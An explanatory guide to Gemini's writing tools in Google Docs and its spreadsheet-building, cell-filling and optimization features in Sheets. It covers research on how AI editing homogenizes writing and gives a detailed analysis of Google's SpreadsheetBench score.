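| Confirmation codes | One character is wrong or missing | The original email |
| Parts of the template with no matching booking | Gemini filled them with plausible text | The traveler's own plans |

The traveler can then highlight the daily plan and use "Help me write" to create a shorter version to share with a friend. The shorter version also needs checking, because shortening the plan could remove a confirmation code or a pickup time.

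### The quality of the writing

WIRED tested the new features on March 10, 2026, and found that Gemini retrieved information from the inbox accurately but wrote bland prose. Bland prose is less of a problem in an itinerary, which mainly needs accurate facts, than in a newsletter or speech, which also needs good writing. Other launch coverage is less useful for judging the quality of the drafts. Engadget, for example, described the Docs tools without reporting a test of their drafts.

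Blandness is partly a matter of taste, but researchers can measure homogenization, the tendency of different people's texts to become more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a general assistant used by many writers may cause this by leading them all toward similar ideas.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) argues that an essay can improve while also becoming more like everyone else's, and that a grader who looks only at quality would miss the second change. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which people with access to AI-generated ideas wrote better stories, but the stories resembled one another more.

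Better scores may also depend on having AI available. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with AI access wrote essays that scored 0.45 points (8%) higher than the control group's average of 5.50. When the students wrote without AI a week later, their essays no longer showed traces of AI text.

### What AI editing changes

Docs users often ask Gemini to revise their own text, which seems less likely to replace their voice than having it write a draft from scratch. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested both uses in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*.

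In the first experiment, researchers asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 people, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, and did not let the other 45 use AI. About half of the people with access had the model write little or none of their essay, and their essays resembled those of the group without AI. Heavy users' essays differed more, and the share of them that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, although they were about as satisfied with them.

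The participants chose how much to use the model, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference. People without a strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write for them.

The second experiment avoids this problem because it compares two revisions of the same draft. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to three AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

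The researchers computed an embedding of each essay before and after revision to measure changes in meaning. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings a short way in many different directions, while all three models' revisions shifted them further and in much the same direction.

The researchers also scored how far each revision changed the mix of words in an essay. A score of 0 means the revision used the same words as the original in the same proportions. Most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, averaged 0.476 on general revisions, and many revisions by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored above 0.7.

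Even when the researchers told the models to make only necessary corrections, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the drafts and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. In the students' revisions, such changes were typically under 5%. Fewer pronouns often means fewer uses of "I" and "we", which makes an essay sound less personal.

Some edits also changed the argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, and that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. In another essay, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to expand on the student's ideas but removed a joke about *Back to the Future*.

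These results do not show how often Gemini in Docs makes such changes, because the researchers prompted the models directly and Google had newer models by December 2026. Docs shows each edit before the user accepts it, so a careful user could catch the reversed sentence. The risk is greater when Gemini suggests dozens of small edits and the user accepts them all at once.

Researchers also disagree about how much the meaning changes. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* reports that Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that AI made them more alike and less complex but kept their core content the same. The loss of variety is therefore better established than the change in meaning.

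### Whether people can restore their own voice

A user who finds a Gemini draft bland can rewrite it by hand. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao et al., 2026) tested how well this works. The 81 participants chose writing tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology letter. They did some of the tasks alone, and for the rest they gave details to OpenAI's o4-mini, which wrote a draft of about 150 words that they then edited for at least two minutes.

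The researchers compared the texts using embeddings that capture an author's style. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

Editing made the drafts more like the participants' own writing (0.55) and less like AI text (0.41). The edited drafts were still much closer in style to AI text than to what the same people wrote alone (1.43). They were also more like one another than the unaided texts were (1.42).

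The participants did not notice this gap. They rated their edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. So a writer who feels that a draft now "sounds like me" may be wrong, at least by this measure. That may matter little to a couple whose vows feel right to them, but more to an employer who receives 50 similar cover letters.

The AI in this study had no sample of the participant's earlier writing to follow. Google's "Writing style" option provides one, so its drafts might match the user's own writing more closely. A user can test this by asking for the same short text with and without a reference file, then comparing both drafts with something they wrote alone.

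### Later additions to Docs

On May 4, 2026, Google introduced saved instructions, which users enter in the Docs side panel and Gemini follows in every conversation (Google, 2026). One of Google's examples is "Use a concise and professional tone for all my documents." An account can have up to 1,000 active saved instructions, according to Android Authority's *You can now stop repeating yourself to Gemini in Google Docs* (2026).

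In September, Google extended custom instructions to the side panels in Gmail, Sheets and Slides, and to Ask Gemini in Drive and Chat (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). A broad instruction now applies in more places than some users may expect. For example, someone who asked for a professional tone with reports in mind may get a stiff birthday invitation. Naming the type of document in the instruction should help. If everyone on a team saves the same instructions, the team's writing could also become more uniform, which may suit a customer service department better than a group of speechwriters.

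At the end of July, Gemini gained features that summarize a comment thread, draft a reply and suggest an edit to the document (Mehrotra, 2026, *Google Docs just gave Gemini four new AI tricks*). The user still has to approve the results (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026, *Dans Google Docs, Gemini peut faire une partie du travail*). If a friend comments on the Nashville itinerary that the flight now leaves at three, Gemini could suggest the new time. The friend may be mistaken, so the traveler should check with the airline before accepting the edit.

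Gemini can also create images, diagrams and infographics inside a document, using the text as context. *Gemini can now make your Google Docs look a lot less boring* (Horne, 2026) gives the example of a diagram that explains a proposal. Users can edit existing visuals too, and can change several images with one prompt. The feature launched only in the web version of Docs. Diagrams need to be checked for factual errors, such as an arrow connecting the wrong boxes, just as text does.

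Docs Live, the tool for drafting by voice, followed in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You can now talk to Gemini directly in your Google Docs*. The cross-app upgrade that month also lets Gemini turn a long Gmail thread into a brief in Docs with goals and next steps. When Gemini drafts an email about an open document, it aims for what Daley calls the user's "typical voice". Mistakes matter more in an email than in a draft document, because the user can correct the document later but not a sent email.

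## Building, filling and optimizing spreadsheets in Sheets

In Sheets, Gemini can build a whole spreadsheet, fill a column or look for the best weekly schedule. This work is harder to check than its writing in Docs, because any reader can see a weak sentence, while the result of a wrong formula looks like any other number. The cells that depend on that result will be wrong too.

### Editing before March 2026

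In October 2025, Gemini could already change an existing spreadsheet in many ways. Google (2025) listed the actions it supported that month:

- Formatting: highlight cells that meet a condition, set a number format, style a range as a table, or freeze rows and columns so that they stay in view.
- Data entry: add checkboxes and dropdown lists, fill a range with a formula, or find and replace text.
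- Structure: insert or delete rows and columns, sort the data, or add a pivot table.
- Filters: create or clear them.

One prompt could combine several of these. In one of Google's examples, Gemini cleans up a sales report by deleting the rows of inactive sales representatives, highlighting those above 120% of quota in green, and adding a "Notes" column. By the end of the month, Gemini could also analyze several tables in the same tab together, according to Google (2025). A shop with orders in one table and stock in another could then ask which products were about to run out.

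These edits and analyses needed a spreadsheet that already had data in it. In an empty one, Gemini could create a table with columns from a prompt such as "Create a table for a full day team event".

### Building a spreadsheet from a prompt

Since the March 2026 release, Gemini can build an entire spreadsheet from one prompt, rather than just a single table. eWeek's *Google Expands Gemini AI Across Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive* describes one of Google's examples, in which a user types "organize my upcoming move". Gemini builds a tracker with utility company contacts and a table comparing the moving quotes in the user's inbox.

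Gemini proposes a plan and, once the user approves it, builds the spreadsheet, with formatted tables, formulas, pivot tables and charts where the task needs them. Google's descriptions differ on when Gemini gathers the data. In March, Kim wrote that it retrieves the details after the user approves the plan. In April, Google said it gathers information before proposing the plan. The order affects what the user can check before approving. A plan written before the search can list only the tables and steps. If Gemini searches first, the plan could also name the quotes it found, and the user might notice that one is missing.

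In either case, approving the plan is different from checking the spreadsheet. Suppose one mover quotes $1,800 including packing, and another quotes $1,500 plus an optional $400 for packing. A table with a single "Price" column makes the second mover look $300 cheaper, although it costs $100 more with packing. Every number in the table would match an email, but the choice of columns is misleading. The user can catch this when reviewing the plan and ask for separate columns for packing, insurance and the date each quote expires.

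Google's 70.48% result on SpreadsheetBench means that Gemini failed almost three in ten tasks, which is reason enough to check its spreadsheets closely.

### Checking a profit and loss dashboard

Kim's main example for businesses is harder to check. A small company asks for a profit and loss (P&L) dashboard based on its "historic service incidents and rate cards". A P&L subtracts a company's costs from its income. The service records show which jobs the company did, and a rate card normally lists the price of each kind of job, so together they are enough to calculate the income.

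These files may contain little about costs. Wages, rent and spare parts are probably in other files, so Gemini has to find those files too. If it doesn't, the figure under "Profit" may be income, or may leave out a large expense. Before approving the plan, the owner should look for the source of each major cost.

Next come the formulas. Suppose the spreadsheet lists the type of job in column B and the hours in column C, with the prices in a separate tab called "Rates". Gemini might calculate the income from the first job like this:

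`=C2*XLOOKUP(B2, Rates!A:A, Rates!B:B)`

The formula looks up the job type in the Rates tab and multiplies its hourly price by the hours. This works until the price changes. If the company raised its price from $90 to $100 an hour on July 1, and did 40 one-hour jobs in each half of the year, its income was $3,600 plus $4,000, or $7,600. A formula that uses the current price for every job gives $8,000. Sheets shows no error message, because the formula is valid. Checking one job from before July by hand would reveal the problem.

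The owner should also click on a few totals to see whether they contain formulas or typed numbers, because both look the same in an unselected cell. A formula such as `=SUM(D2:D81)` updates when someone corrects a job above it, but a typed number doesn't.

### Changing an existing spreadsheet

Gemini can also add to an existing spreadsheet. For example, Google's April announcement includes the prompt "add scorecards and bar charts above my sales and inventory data". (A scorecard is a box that shows a single important figure, such as total sales.) By default, Gemini can use several tabs to answer one prompt, and the user can select particular tabs for it to focus on.

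For a smaller edit, such as highlighting values below 100, Gemini shows an "Action preview card" with the details of the change, according to Google's help page for Gemini in Sheets. The user clicks "Apply" to make the change and can click "Undo" to reverse it until they make another change. After that, they have to restore an earlier version of the file.

If the user asks for a dropdown list without saying where to put it, Gemini adds it in the empty column furthest to the right. Google recommends including a phrase such as "Use Google Search" in the prompt when the user wants a web search.

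When a user asks for a chart in the side panel and inserts it, Gemini puts it in a new tab along with a copy of the data. The user can edit the chart, but it stays linked to the copy. If the user later corrects an expense in the original table, the chart will still show the old amount. This appears only in a tip on the help page, and a team that reviews the same chart every month could easily miss it. Users can quickly test for this by changing a number in the original table and checking whether the chart updates.

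In the side panel, "Analysis steps" shows the stages of Gemini's analysis, and "Show code" shows the code it used. The code helps only people who can read it, but the steps may reveal that Gemini left out a month or treated blank cells as zeros. Both are best checked right away, because the conversation disappears when the user reloads the browser, reopens the spreadsheet or goes offline.

*Gemini in Google Sheets is making spreadsheets less painful on Android* (Sood, 2026) reported that Gemini can summarize a table, look for patterns and create charts on a phone, but that formula generation and more advanced formatting still require the web version.

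For very large datasets, companies can connect Sheets to BigQuery, Google's cloud database. Since October 2026, they have been able to ask Gemini questions about that data, according to Releasebot. Gemini queries the full dataset in BigQuery, including rows that don't appear in the spreadsheet.

### Sheets canvas

In August 2026, Google added Sheets canvas, which turns a spreadsheet into a small app from a prompt (Google, *Use Sheets canvas to visualize data in custom, interactive mini-apps*, 2026). Birnbaum (2026), in *Bring your spreadsheet data to life with Sheets canvas*, gives examples such as seating charts and study trackers. The apps can write to the spreadsheet as well as read from it, so a couple planning a wedding could update their guest list by rearranging guests in a seating chart.

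According to Google's *Create a Sheets canvas*, the canvas tool may not be available in the mobile app or for tabs with too much data. Workspace users on the Standard and Plus plans can create 60 canvases a month.

In November, Google began letting users publish a canvas at its own link. Viewers can interact with the canvas but can't change the data, and they don't need access to the spreadsheet. The link has a separate audience setting, so a user can open a canvas to a whole company even if only five people can open the file. Users should check what a canvas displays before publishing it, because a staff seating plan, for example, might include dietary or medical notes meant only for the organizers.

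### The AI function behind Fill with Gemini

Fill with Gemini handles a narrower job, which is to complete the cells of a table. It relies on the AI function, a formula that Google (2025) introduced in June 2025. The formula has two parts:

`=AI("prompt", range)`

The prompt is the instruction, and the range, which is optional, is the set of cells it refers to. In one of Google's examples, a shop sorts its messages from customers with this formula:

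`=AI("Categorize the customer inquiry as a compliment, exchange request, or return request.", C2)`

The user enters the formula, selects the cell and clicks "Generate and Insert". Gemini then reads the message in C2 and writes the category. Copying the formula down the column applies the same instruction to each message.

The function has several limits that ordinary formulas don't, according to Google's help page for it:

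- It sees only part of the user's data. It does not have access to the entire spreadsheet or to other files in Drive, so Google strongly recommends specifying a range.
- It does not work inside another formula. A user who wants to count complaints has to put the AI function in one column and the ordinary counting formula somewhere else.
- Its answers do not update by themselves. The user has to click "Refresh and Insert" to get a new one.
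- Its answers are text. This rules out charts and images, and it may also affect numbers. The `SUM` function skips numbers stored as text, so a user who has looked up a column of prices should make sure that Sheets can add them up.

The version history also attributes each generated answer to the person who clicked the button, even if that person never read it.

### How Fill with Gemini works out what a column means

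Users don't have to write a formula to use Fill with Gemini. In Kim's example, a company adds two columns, "Praise or Complaint?" and "Suggested Response", to a long list of customer feedback. Gemini infers from the column names that it should sort each message and draft a reply.

A completed cell gives Gemini more to go on, because it also shows the length and style the user wants. The following table uses an imaginary bakery to show how the same message could lead to different results:

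| Column name | Cell the user completed | What Gemini would probably write in the other rows |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Delivery | One-word topics, such as "Price" or "Taste" |
| Topic | Cake arrived 40 minutes late | A short description of each message |
| Suggested Response | Hi Maya, so sorry about the wait! | Short, friendly replies that use the customer's name |
| Suggested Response | Dear Ms. Lopez, we regret the delay. | Formal replies that use the customer's surname |

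Column names can also lead to bad answers. "The cake was delicious but it came 40 minutes late" is both praise and a complaint, but the name "Praise or Complaint?" suggests that Gemini should choose one. If it chooses "Praise", the late delivery isn't counted as a complaint. A better name would be "Praise, Complaint or Both?".

Google (2026) describes two ways to start:

- Drag from a completed cell. If the column has at least one, the user drags down from it and Gemini fills the rows below, based on the context of the table.
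- Select several empty cells and click "Fill". Gemini can complete them automatically if the column has at least one completed cell, or the user can write a prompt.

These instructions are stricter than Kim's example, where column names seemed to be enough. Google doesn't say whether a column name counts as a completed cell. Typing the first answer by hand avoids the question and gives Gemini an example to follow.

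A prompt is useful when the answers have to come from a fixed list. The bakery might write, "Label each message Praise, Complaint or Both. Use no other words." It could then count the complaints with `=COUNTIF(B2:B301,"Complaint")`. That formula counts only cells that contain that word and nothing else, so it would miss any that Gemini labeled "Negative" or "Complaint about delivery". If the counts for all three labels added up to less than the number of messages, the bakery would know that Gemini had used other labels.

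Fill with Gemini runs on the AI function, so it also can't look things up in the bakery's other files. If the refund policy is in a Google Doc, Gemini may write a reply that offers a refund the bakery doesn't give. The bakery could copy the relevant rule into a column next to the messages and write the AI function by hand, with a range such as `A2:B2` that covers both the message and the rule.

### Web sources in each cell

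Gemini can also fill a table with information from the web. For example, a person comparing holiday destinations could list ten cities and have Gemini add typical hotel prices. Since October 2026, Gemini has shown the web sources for each value in its cell, so the person can check the prices without having to search for all ten again.

Sood (2026), in *Gemini in Google Sheets is getting faster, smarter, and easier to trust*, welcomed the change but noted that citing a source does not guarantee accuracy. In one of Google's own examples for the AI function, the user asks for the current capital of Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan renamed the city from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and back to Astana in 2022, so Gemini could cite a genuine article from 2020 and still give the outdated answer "Nur-Sultan".

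The citations cover web sources, so they help less with judgments based on evidence already in the table, such as whether a message is a complaint. They also appear only in the web version of Sheets, so a colleague who opens the table on a phone won't see them.

### How much one request uses

The same update raised the number of cells Gemini can fill in a single request from 350 to 3,000. Google's help pages gave the earlier limit and said that if a user selected more cells, Gemini generated only the first 350. HelenTech's *Google スプレッドシート、Gemini が入力したセルの値ごとにウェブ上の情報源を表示。処理できるセルは最大 3,000 に* (2026) reported that Google also promised faster responses and more consistent answers from cell to cell. Google claims that Gemini can be up to 55 times faster than manual entry on certain 500-cell tasks.

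A request of that size uses much of a typical business user's monthly allowance. Google calls Fill with Gemini "an entry point to the existing AI function", and its April announcement applies that function's limits to the feature. On the Standard and Plus plans, one full request uses 3,000 of the 5,000 cells allowed each month (60%), so a second would exceed the limit. With AI Expanded Access, a full request uses 12% of the allowance, so a user can make eight a month.

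The number of columns matters as much as the number of rows. In Kim's feedback example, Gemini fills two cells for each message, so an employee on a Standard plan would reach the limit after 2,500 messages.

Retries count too, so it makes sense to try the prompt on 20 rows first, preferably including some difficult cases. If the company then fills 3,000 cells, nobody is likely to read them all, but it can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. A rough statistical guide called the rule of three says that if a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the error rate in the whole set is probably below 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. If a sample of 100 cells contains no errors, the company can be fairly confident that no more than about 90 of the 3,000 cells (3%) are wrong. That would be good enough for spotting the most common complaints, but not for deciding which customers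 get a refund.

### Optimization in Sheets

Some spreadsheet problems, such as dividing a budget among projects or assigning staff to shifts, involve finding the best of a huge number of possible answers. Gemini uses Google's OR-Tools for these problems. Lichocki (2024) describes OR-Tools as mature, open-source software with many solvers (programs that search for the best solution). Different solvers suit different problems, such as planning delivery routes or choosing order quantities. Google's announcements and help page for Sheets don't specify which solvers Gemini uses.

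Sheets users could already run a solver through OpenSolver, a separate add-on in the Google Workspace Marketplace that can use Glop, one of the solvers in OR-Tools. Such tools normally require users to express the problem in mathematical terms themselves, while Google's new feature lets them describe it in ordinary language.

A solver needs three things:

- Variables are the decisions it can make, such as who works which shift.
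- The objective is the quantity it should make as large or as small as possible, such as profit or cost.
- Constraints are the rules a solution must follow, such as one person per shift.

Gemini most likely translates the user's description into these three parts and passes them to the solver. The solver is very reliable at finding the best solution to the problem it receives. The translation is less reliable, because neither Gemini nor the solver can apply a rule that is missing from both the prompt and the spreadsheet.

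### A worked example

Suppose a sandwich shop needs one person to cover lunch and another to cover dinner. The owner estimates how much each employee earns the shop on each shift:

| Employee | Lunch | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $120 | $200 |
| Ben | $90 | $190 |
| Cho | $100 | Not available |

Starting with the largest number is natural, but it doesn't lead to the best plan here. Ana earns $200 at dinner, so the owner gives her that shift. Cho is then the best choice for lunch at $100, for a total of $300.

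To set the problem up for a solver, each possible assignment gets a variable that equals 1 if it is part of the plan and 0 if it isn't. The first letter stands for the employee and the second for the shift, so AL is Ana at lunch and BD is Ben at dinner. Cho needs only one variable, CL. The objective is to maximize the shop's earnings:

120·AL + 200·AD + 90·BL + 190·BD + 100·CL

The constraints are:

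- AL + BL + CL = 1 (exactly one person works lunch)
- AD + BD = 1 (exactly one person works dinner)
- AL + AD ≤ 1 (Ana works at most one shift)
- BL + BD ≤ 1 (Ben works at most one shift)

Only four plans follow all of these rules:

| Lunch | Dinner | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | $310 |
| Cho | Ana | $300 |
| Ben | Ana | $290 |
| Cho | Ben | $290 |

The best plan puts Ana at lunch and Ben at dinner. Ben earns $10 less than Ana at dinner, but Ana earns $20 more than Cho at lunch, so the shop gains $10 overall. Starting with the largest number misses this plan because it puts Ana at dinner, where she earns the most, without considering that she is harder to replace at lunch.

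The owner could compare four plans by hand, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of plans grows. If any of ten people can work each of 14 shifts in a week, there are 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, ways to fill the schedule before any other rules apply. Solvers avoid checking every plan by ruling out whole groups of plans at once.

One common method, branch and bound, works like this in the sandwich shop. The solver first ignores the rule against working both shifts. Ana is the best choice for each, which gives $120 + $200 = $320, so no valid plan can earn more than that. Ana can't actually work both, so the solver considers two cases:

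1. Ana does not work lunch. The best plan is then Cho at lunch and Ana at dinner, for $300.
2. Ana does not work dinner. The best plan is then Ana at lunch and Ben at dinner, for $310.

Every valid plan belongs to at least one of these cases, so $310 must be the maximum. The solver has proved this without checking the two $290 plans. In a larger problem, it would keep splitting the cases and drop any that could not beat the best plan found so far.

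### When the prompt leaves out a rule

Now suppose Ben has an evening class and can't work dinner, but the owner forgets to mention it. The solver still assigns Ana to lunch and Ben to dinner. This schedule is correct for the problem it was given, but the shop can't use it. If nobody notices until the evening, Ana will have already worked lunch and the shop will have no one to work dinner.

Adding the missing rule, BD = 0, makes the best possible total $300, because only Ana can now work dinner and Cho is the best choice for lunch. The $310 total was never possible. The $300 plan happens to be the one the owner would have reached by starting with the largest number.

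The omission is hard to notice because a missing rule gives the solver more plans to choose from, so the best total can only stay the same or improve. An unexpectedly good result is therefore a reason to look for a missing rule. Before using a schedule, the owner can ask Gemini to list every rule it applied, then show the plan to the people in it, including Ben, who would spot the problem in seconds.

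One sample prompt on Google's help page has a similar gap. In it, the user asks Gemini to choose a set of projects with the highest total net present value (the value of a project's future income in today's money, minus its costs) but doesn't give a budget. If the spreadsheet doesn't contain one either, the best answer is to approve every project with a positive net present value. A manager with $1 million to spend would need to add that limit.

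Another sample prompt, with more complete rules, is to order 1,000 units as cheaply as possible with no more than 40% from any one supplier. If three suppliers charge $5, $6 and $8 per unit, the best plan is to buy 400 units from each of the two cheaper ones and 200 from the third, for $6,000. Buying everything from the cheapest would cost $5,000, so the 40% rule adds $1,000 but keeps the company from depending on one supplier. With only two suppliers, no plan would satisfy the rules, because they could provide at most 800 units, and Gemini should report the conflict. If it returned a plan anyway, the user should check which rule it had broken.

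### Preferences and uncertain numbers

In Kim's scheduling example, Gemini must maximize profit "while balancing staff availability and required skills". The word "balancing" is somewhat ambiguous, so it is clearer to tell Gemini which rules it must follow and how much the others matter. Ben's evening class is a fixed rule, but if he had no class and just preferred not to work dinner, the owner could tell Gemini to treat that preference as worth $15. The plan with Ben at dinner would then score $295 instead of $310, and the $300 plan with Cho and Ana would rank first. If Gemini treated the preference as a fixed rule, Ben would never work dinner, even on a night when it would earn the shop an extra $500.

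The earnings are also only estimates. If Ana would actually earn $215 at dinner, the plan with Cho at lunch would bring in $315, which is $5 more than the supposed best plan. A restaurant's takings can easily vary by more than that between evenings, so the owner has little reason to insist on the $310 plan if the staff prefer the other one. To test how much the result depends on the estimates, the owner can change the most uncertain figures by 10% and run the problem again. If the same plan comes out best each time, it is a safer choice.

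## What the SpreadsheetBench score measures

Google's main evidence for the quality of Gemini's spreadsheets is its 70.48% score on the full SpreadsheetBench. In March 2026, Google wrote that this result "not only exceeds competitors but nears human expert ability". Google left out details that both comparisons depend on.

### The questions

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built SpreadsheetBench from 912 questions posted on four Excel forums and blogs. They kept questions that someone had already solved and that a computer could mark, and left out those about buttons, forms and other features specific to Excel. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, condense each rambling forum thread into a single request, which people then checked. The requests average 86 words and often mention what the user has already tried.

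In SpreadsheetBench, 80% of the spreadsheets have fewer than 50 rows, more than a third contain several tables, and over 40% have tables with missing, incomplete or nested headers.

In one task, column A lists mailings whose names include a date. A small table in columns D and E pairs each month's number with its abbreviation, and the user wants the right month next to each mailing. These are three of the twelve rows, with the correct answers in column B:

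| Row | A | B | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2014_09_D2_Reminder_EN | SEP | 01 | JAN |
| 7 | 2014_10_Renew_1_FS0L | OCT | 05 | MAY |
| 13 | 2014_11_Advanced_NTX_EN | NOV | 11 | NOV |

The user asks for the month whose number appears in "any part" of the name. Taken literally, this goes wrong, because "2014" contains "01". A formula that stops at the first match would put JAN in all twelve rows. If the codes are stored as text, a formula that reads only the sixth and seventh characters of the name gives the right answer:

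`=XLOOKUP(MID(A3,6,2), D$3:D$14, E$3:E$14)`

### How the test marks an answer

Each request specifies where the answer should go, in this case cells B3 to B14. A program compares those cells with an answer file, and the answer fails if any cell is wrong.

A solution can also be right by luck, so the researchers had people make two more versions of most spreadsheets with different data. This brought the total to 2,729 test cases, or about three per question. The extra versions often include awkward details such as an empty cell. In one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o treated an empty cell as zero and entered a result where the answer should have been blank.

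Suppose an AI uses the formula above, and it works on two versions of the mailing list. In the third, some names begin with "Promo_", so the month is no longer in the sixth and seventh characters. Ma and colleagues offer two ways to score this:

- With partial credit, the AI gets two thirds of a point, because it passed two of the three test cases.
- With all-or-nothing credit, it gets no points, because it failed one.

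In both cases, the final score is the average over all questions:

partial-credit score = average of (test cases passed ÷ test cases in the question)

all-or-nothing score = questions with every test case passed ÷ all questions

GPT-4o scored 18.35% with partial credit and 15.02% without it. The second figure is exactly 137 of the 912 questions.

The researchers also checked the marking program by having a person review GPT-4o's answers to 50 questions. The program had not passed any wrong answers, but 3.8% of the test cases it marked as failed were correct. This happened when GPT-4o had added something extra, such as a row of headers.

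A larger gap in the marking is that it compares only cell values, so a total typed as a number can pass as well as one calculated by a formula. It also ignores charts and formatting.

Every SpreadsheetBench question comes with a spreadsheet that already contains the data. The score therefore measures Gemini's ability to edit an existing spreadsheet more than its ability to build one from a user's emails and files, which was the main feature in Google's announcement.

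### The human experts

For the human score, Ma and colleagues hired four Excel experts and gave them 50 of the 912 questions. The experts wrote formulas or code rather than typing in the answers, and the work took no more than a day. They scored 71.33% with partial credit (107 of 150 test cases) and 62.00% without it (31 of 50 questions).

Fifty questions is a small sample. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives, for the all-or-nothing score:

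1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 50) = 0.135, or 13.5 percentage points

The partial-credit score has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the experts could plausibly have scored anywhere from 60% to 82% if they had answered all 912 questions. This range doesn't account for how much other experts might differ from these four.

Google's text doesn't give the human score it used. "Nears human expert ability" makes sense only if that score was 71.33%, which includes partial credit, because Gemini's 70.48% is well above the other human score, 62.00%. Either Gemini's score also includes partial credit, or Google compared an all-or-nothing score with a partial-credit one, which would understate Gemini's performance relative to the human experts.

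Other companies' results make it more likely that the score includes partial credit. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) compares the agent's partial-credit score of 45.54% with the same human figure of 71.33%. In October 2025, the startup Shortcut reported a score of 59.25%, which equals 540⅓ questions out of 912, and partial credit produces thirds of a question.

### Where 70.48% could come from

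Google has not said whether it gave partial credit or how many times it ran the test. When it released the spreadsheet builder in April, Google repeated the figure without adding any details. The number itself rules out some explanations, since 70.48% of 912 is about 642.8 questions:

| Possible explanation | Closest possible result | Matches 70.48%? |
|---|---|---|
| One run, all-or-nothing | 643 of 912 = 70.50% | No |
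| One run, partial credit in thirds | 642⅔ of 912 = 70.47% | No |
| Share of all test cases passed | 1,923 of 2,729 = 70.47% | No |
| Average of four runs | 642¾ of 912 = 70.48% | Yes |
| One run, with four questions missing | 640 of 908 = 70.48% | Yes |

A few questions have fewer than three test cases, so partial credit can also come in halves. No combination of halves and thirds gives 70.48% either.

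Google's score is most likely an average of several runs, and it could be an average of either kind of score. Averaging would also be good practice, because a single run can score unusually high by chance. Another possible explanation is that some questions were missing. When Microsoft tested Anthropic's Claude in 2025, it got results for only 895 of the 912 questions and calculated the score from those. But Google wrote that it used the full dataset, which makes this explanation less likely.

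The official *SpreadsheetBench* website, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, listed 70.48% as the top score on the full set. It labels the measure "Pass@1", which normally means success on the first attempt. Testers often estimate Pass@1 by averaging several runs, so the label is consistent with an averaged score but doesn't prove that this one was averaged.

### How far the score supports Google's claim

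Even with many runs, the result depends on which 912 questions the researchers happened to choose. If they are treated as a random sample of similar forum questions, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(0.7048 × 0.2952 ÷ 912) = 0.030, or 3 percentage points

Gemini's success rate on such questions is therefore probably between 67.5% and 73.4%. With partial credit, the margin would be slightly smaller.

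The human score is much less certain. Gemini is 0.85 points below it, which is far less than the human score's 11-point margin of error. "Nears human expert ability" is a fair description of the two published scores, but they can't show whether Gemini is slightly worse than an expert, slightly better, or several points away in either direction.

The claim to be ahead of competitors also rests on a small gap. Shortcut's *SpreadsheetBench Verified* (2025) put the best score on the full set at 68.9% in December 2025. Gemini beat that by 1.6 points, or about 14 questions. The 3-point margin doesn't apply directly to this gap, because both systems answered the same questions. Judging the gap would require knowing how often each system succeeded where the other failed, and Google has not published Gemini's answers.

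Differences in software can change the score by about as much as Gemini's lead. The original researchers used Excel on Windows and reported an all-or-nothing score of 15.02% for GPT-4o, while OpenAI used LibreOffice, a free office suite, on a Mac and reported 13.38%. Some of this difference may be chance. Gemini had the highest published score in March 2026, but its lead was too small to show that it was the better tool.

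### Scores before and after Gemini's

Scores on the full set rose quickly in 2025. In September, *Building Agent Mode in Excel* (tmobrien, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Excel blog, reported 57.2% for a new version of Copilot. Microsoft ran the test itself, using the researchers' marking program. The post also warned that the test misses much of what makes Excel useful, including pivot tables and charts.

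Shortcut (2025) reported its score of 59.25% the following month and called it the first "verified" result, meaning the researchers who maintain the test ran it themselves through a connection the company provided. "Unverified" results come from outside parties such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

Gemini held first place for about three months, until the spreadsheet agent in WPS, a Chinese office suite, scored 73.46% in June 2026 (GMT8 Press, *WPS AI Excel Agent tops the SpreadsheetBench leaderboard, surpassing Microsoft and OpenAI*, 2026). 齐鲁晚报's *WPS AI表格Agent登顶国际榜单，首次超越人类专家水平* (2026) dates the new ranking to June 16 and describes WPS as the first to pass the level of human experts. This is true only for the partial-credit human score, because Gemini and the previous leader had already passed the other human score, 62.00%.

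| Date | System | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Copilot in Excel | 20.0% | Run by hand on 50 questions, with one test case each |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 45.54% | OpenAI's own test, with partial credit |
| September 2025 | Copilot's Agent Mode | 57.2% | Microsoft's own test |
| October 2025 | Shortcut | 59.25% | Run by the test's maintainers |
| March 2026 | Gemini in Sheets | 70.48% | Method not published |
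| June 2026 | WPS AI | 73.46% | Scoring rule not reported |

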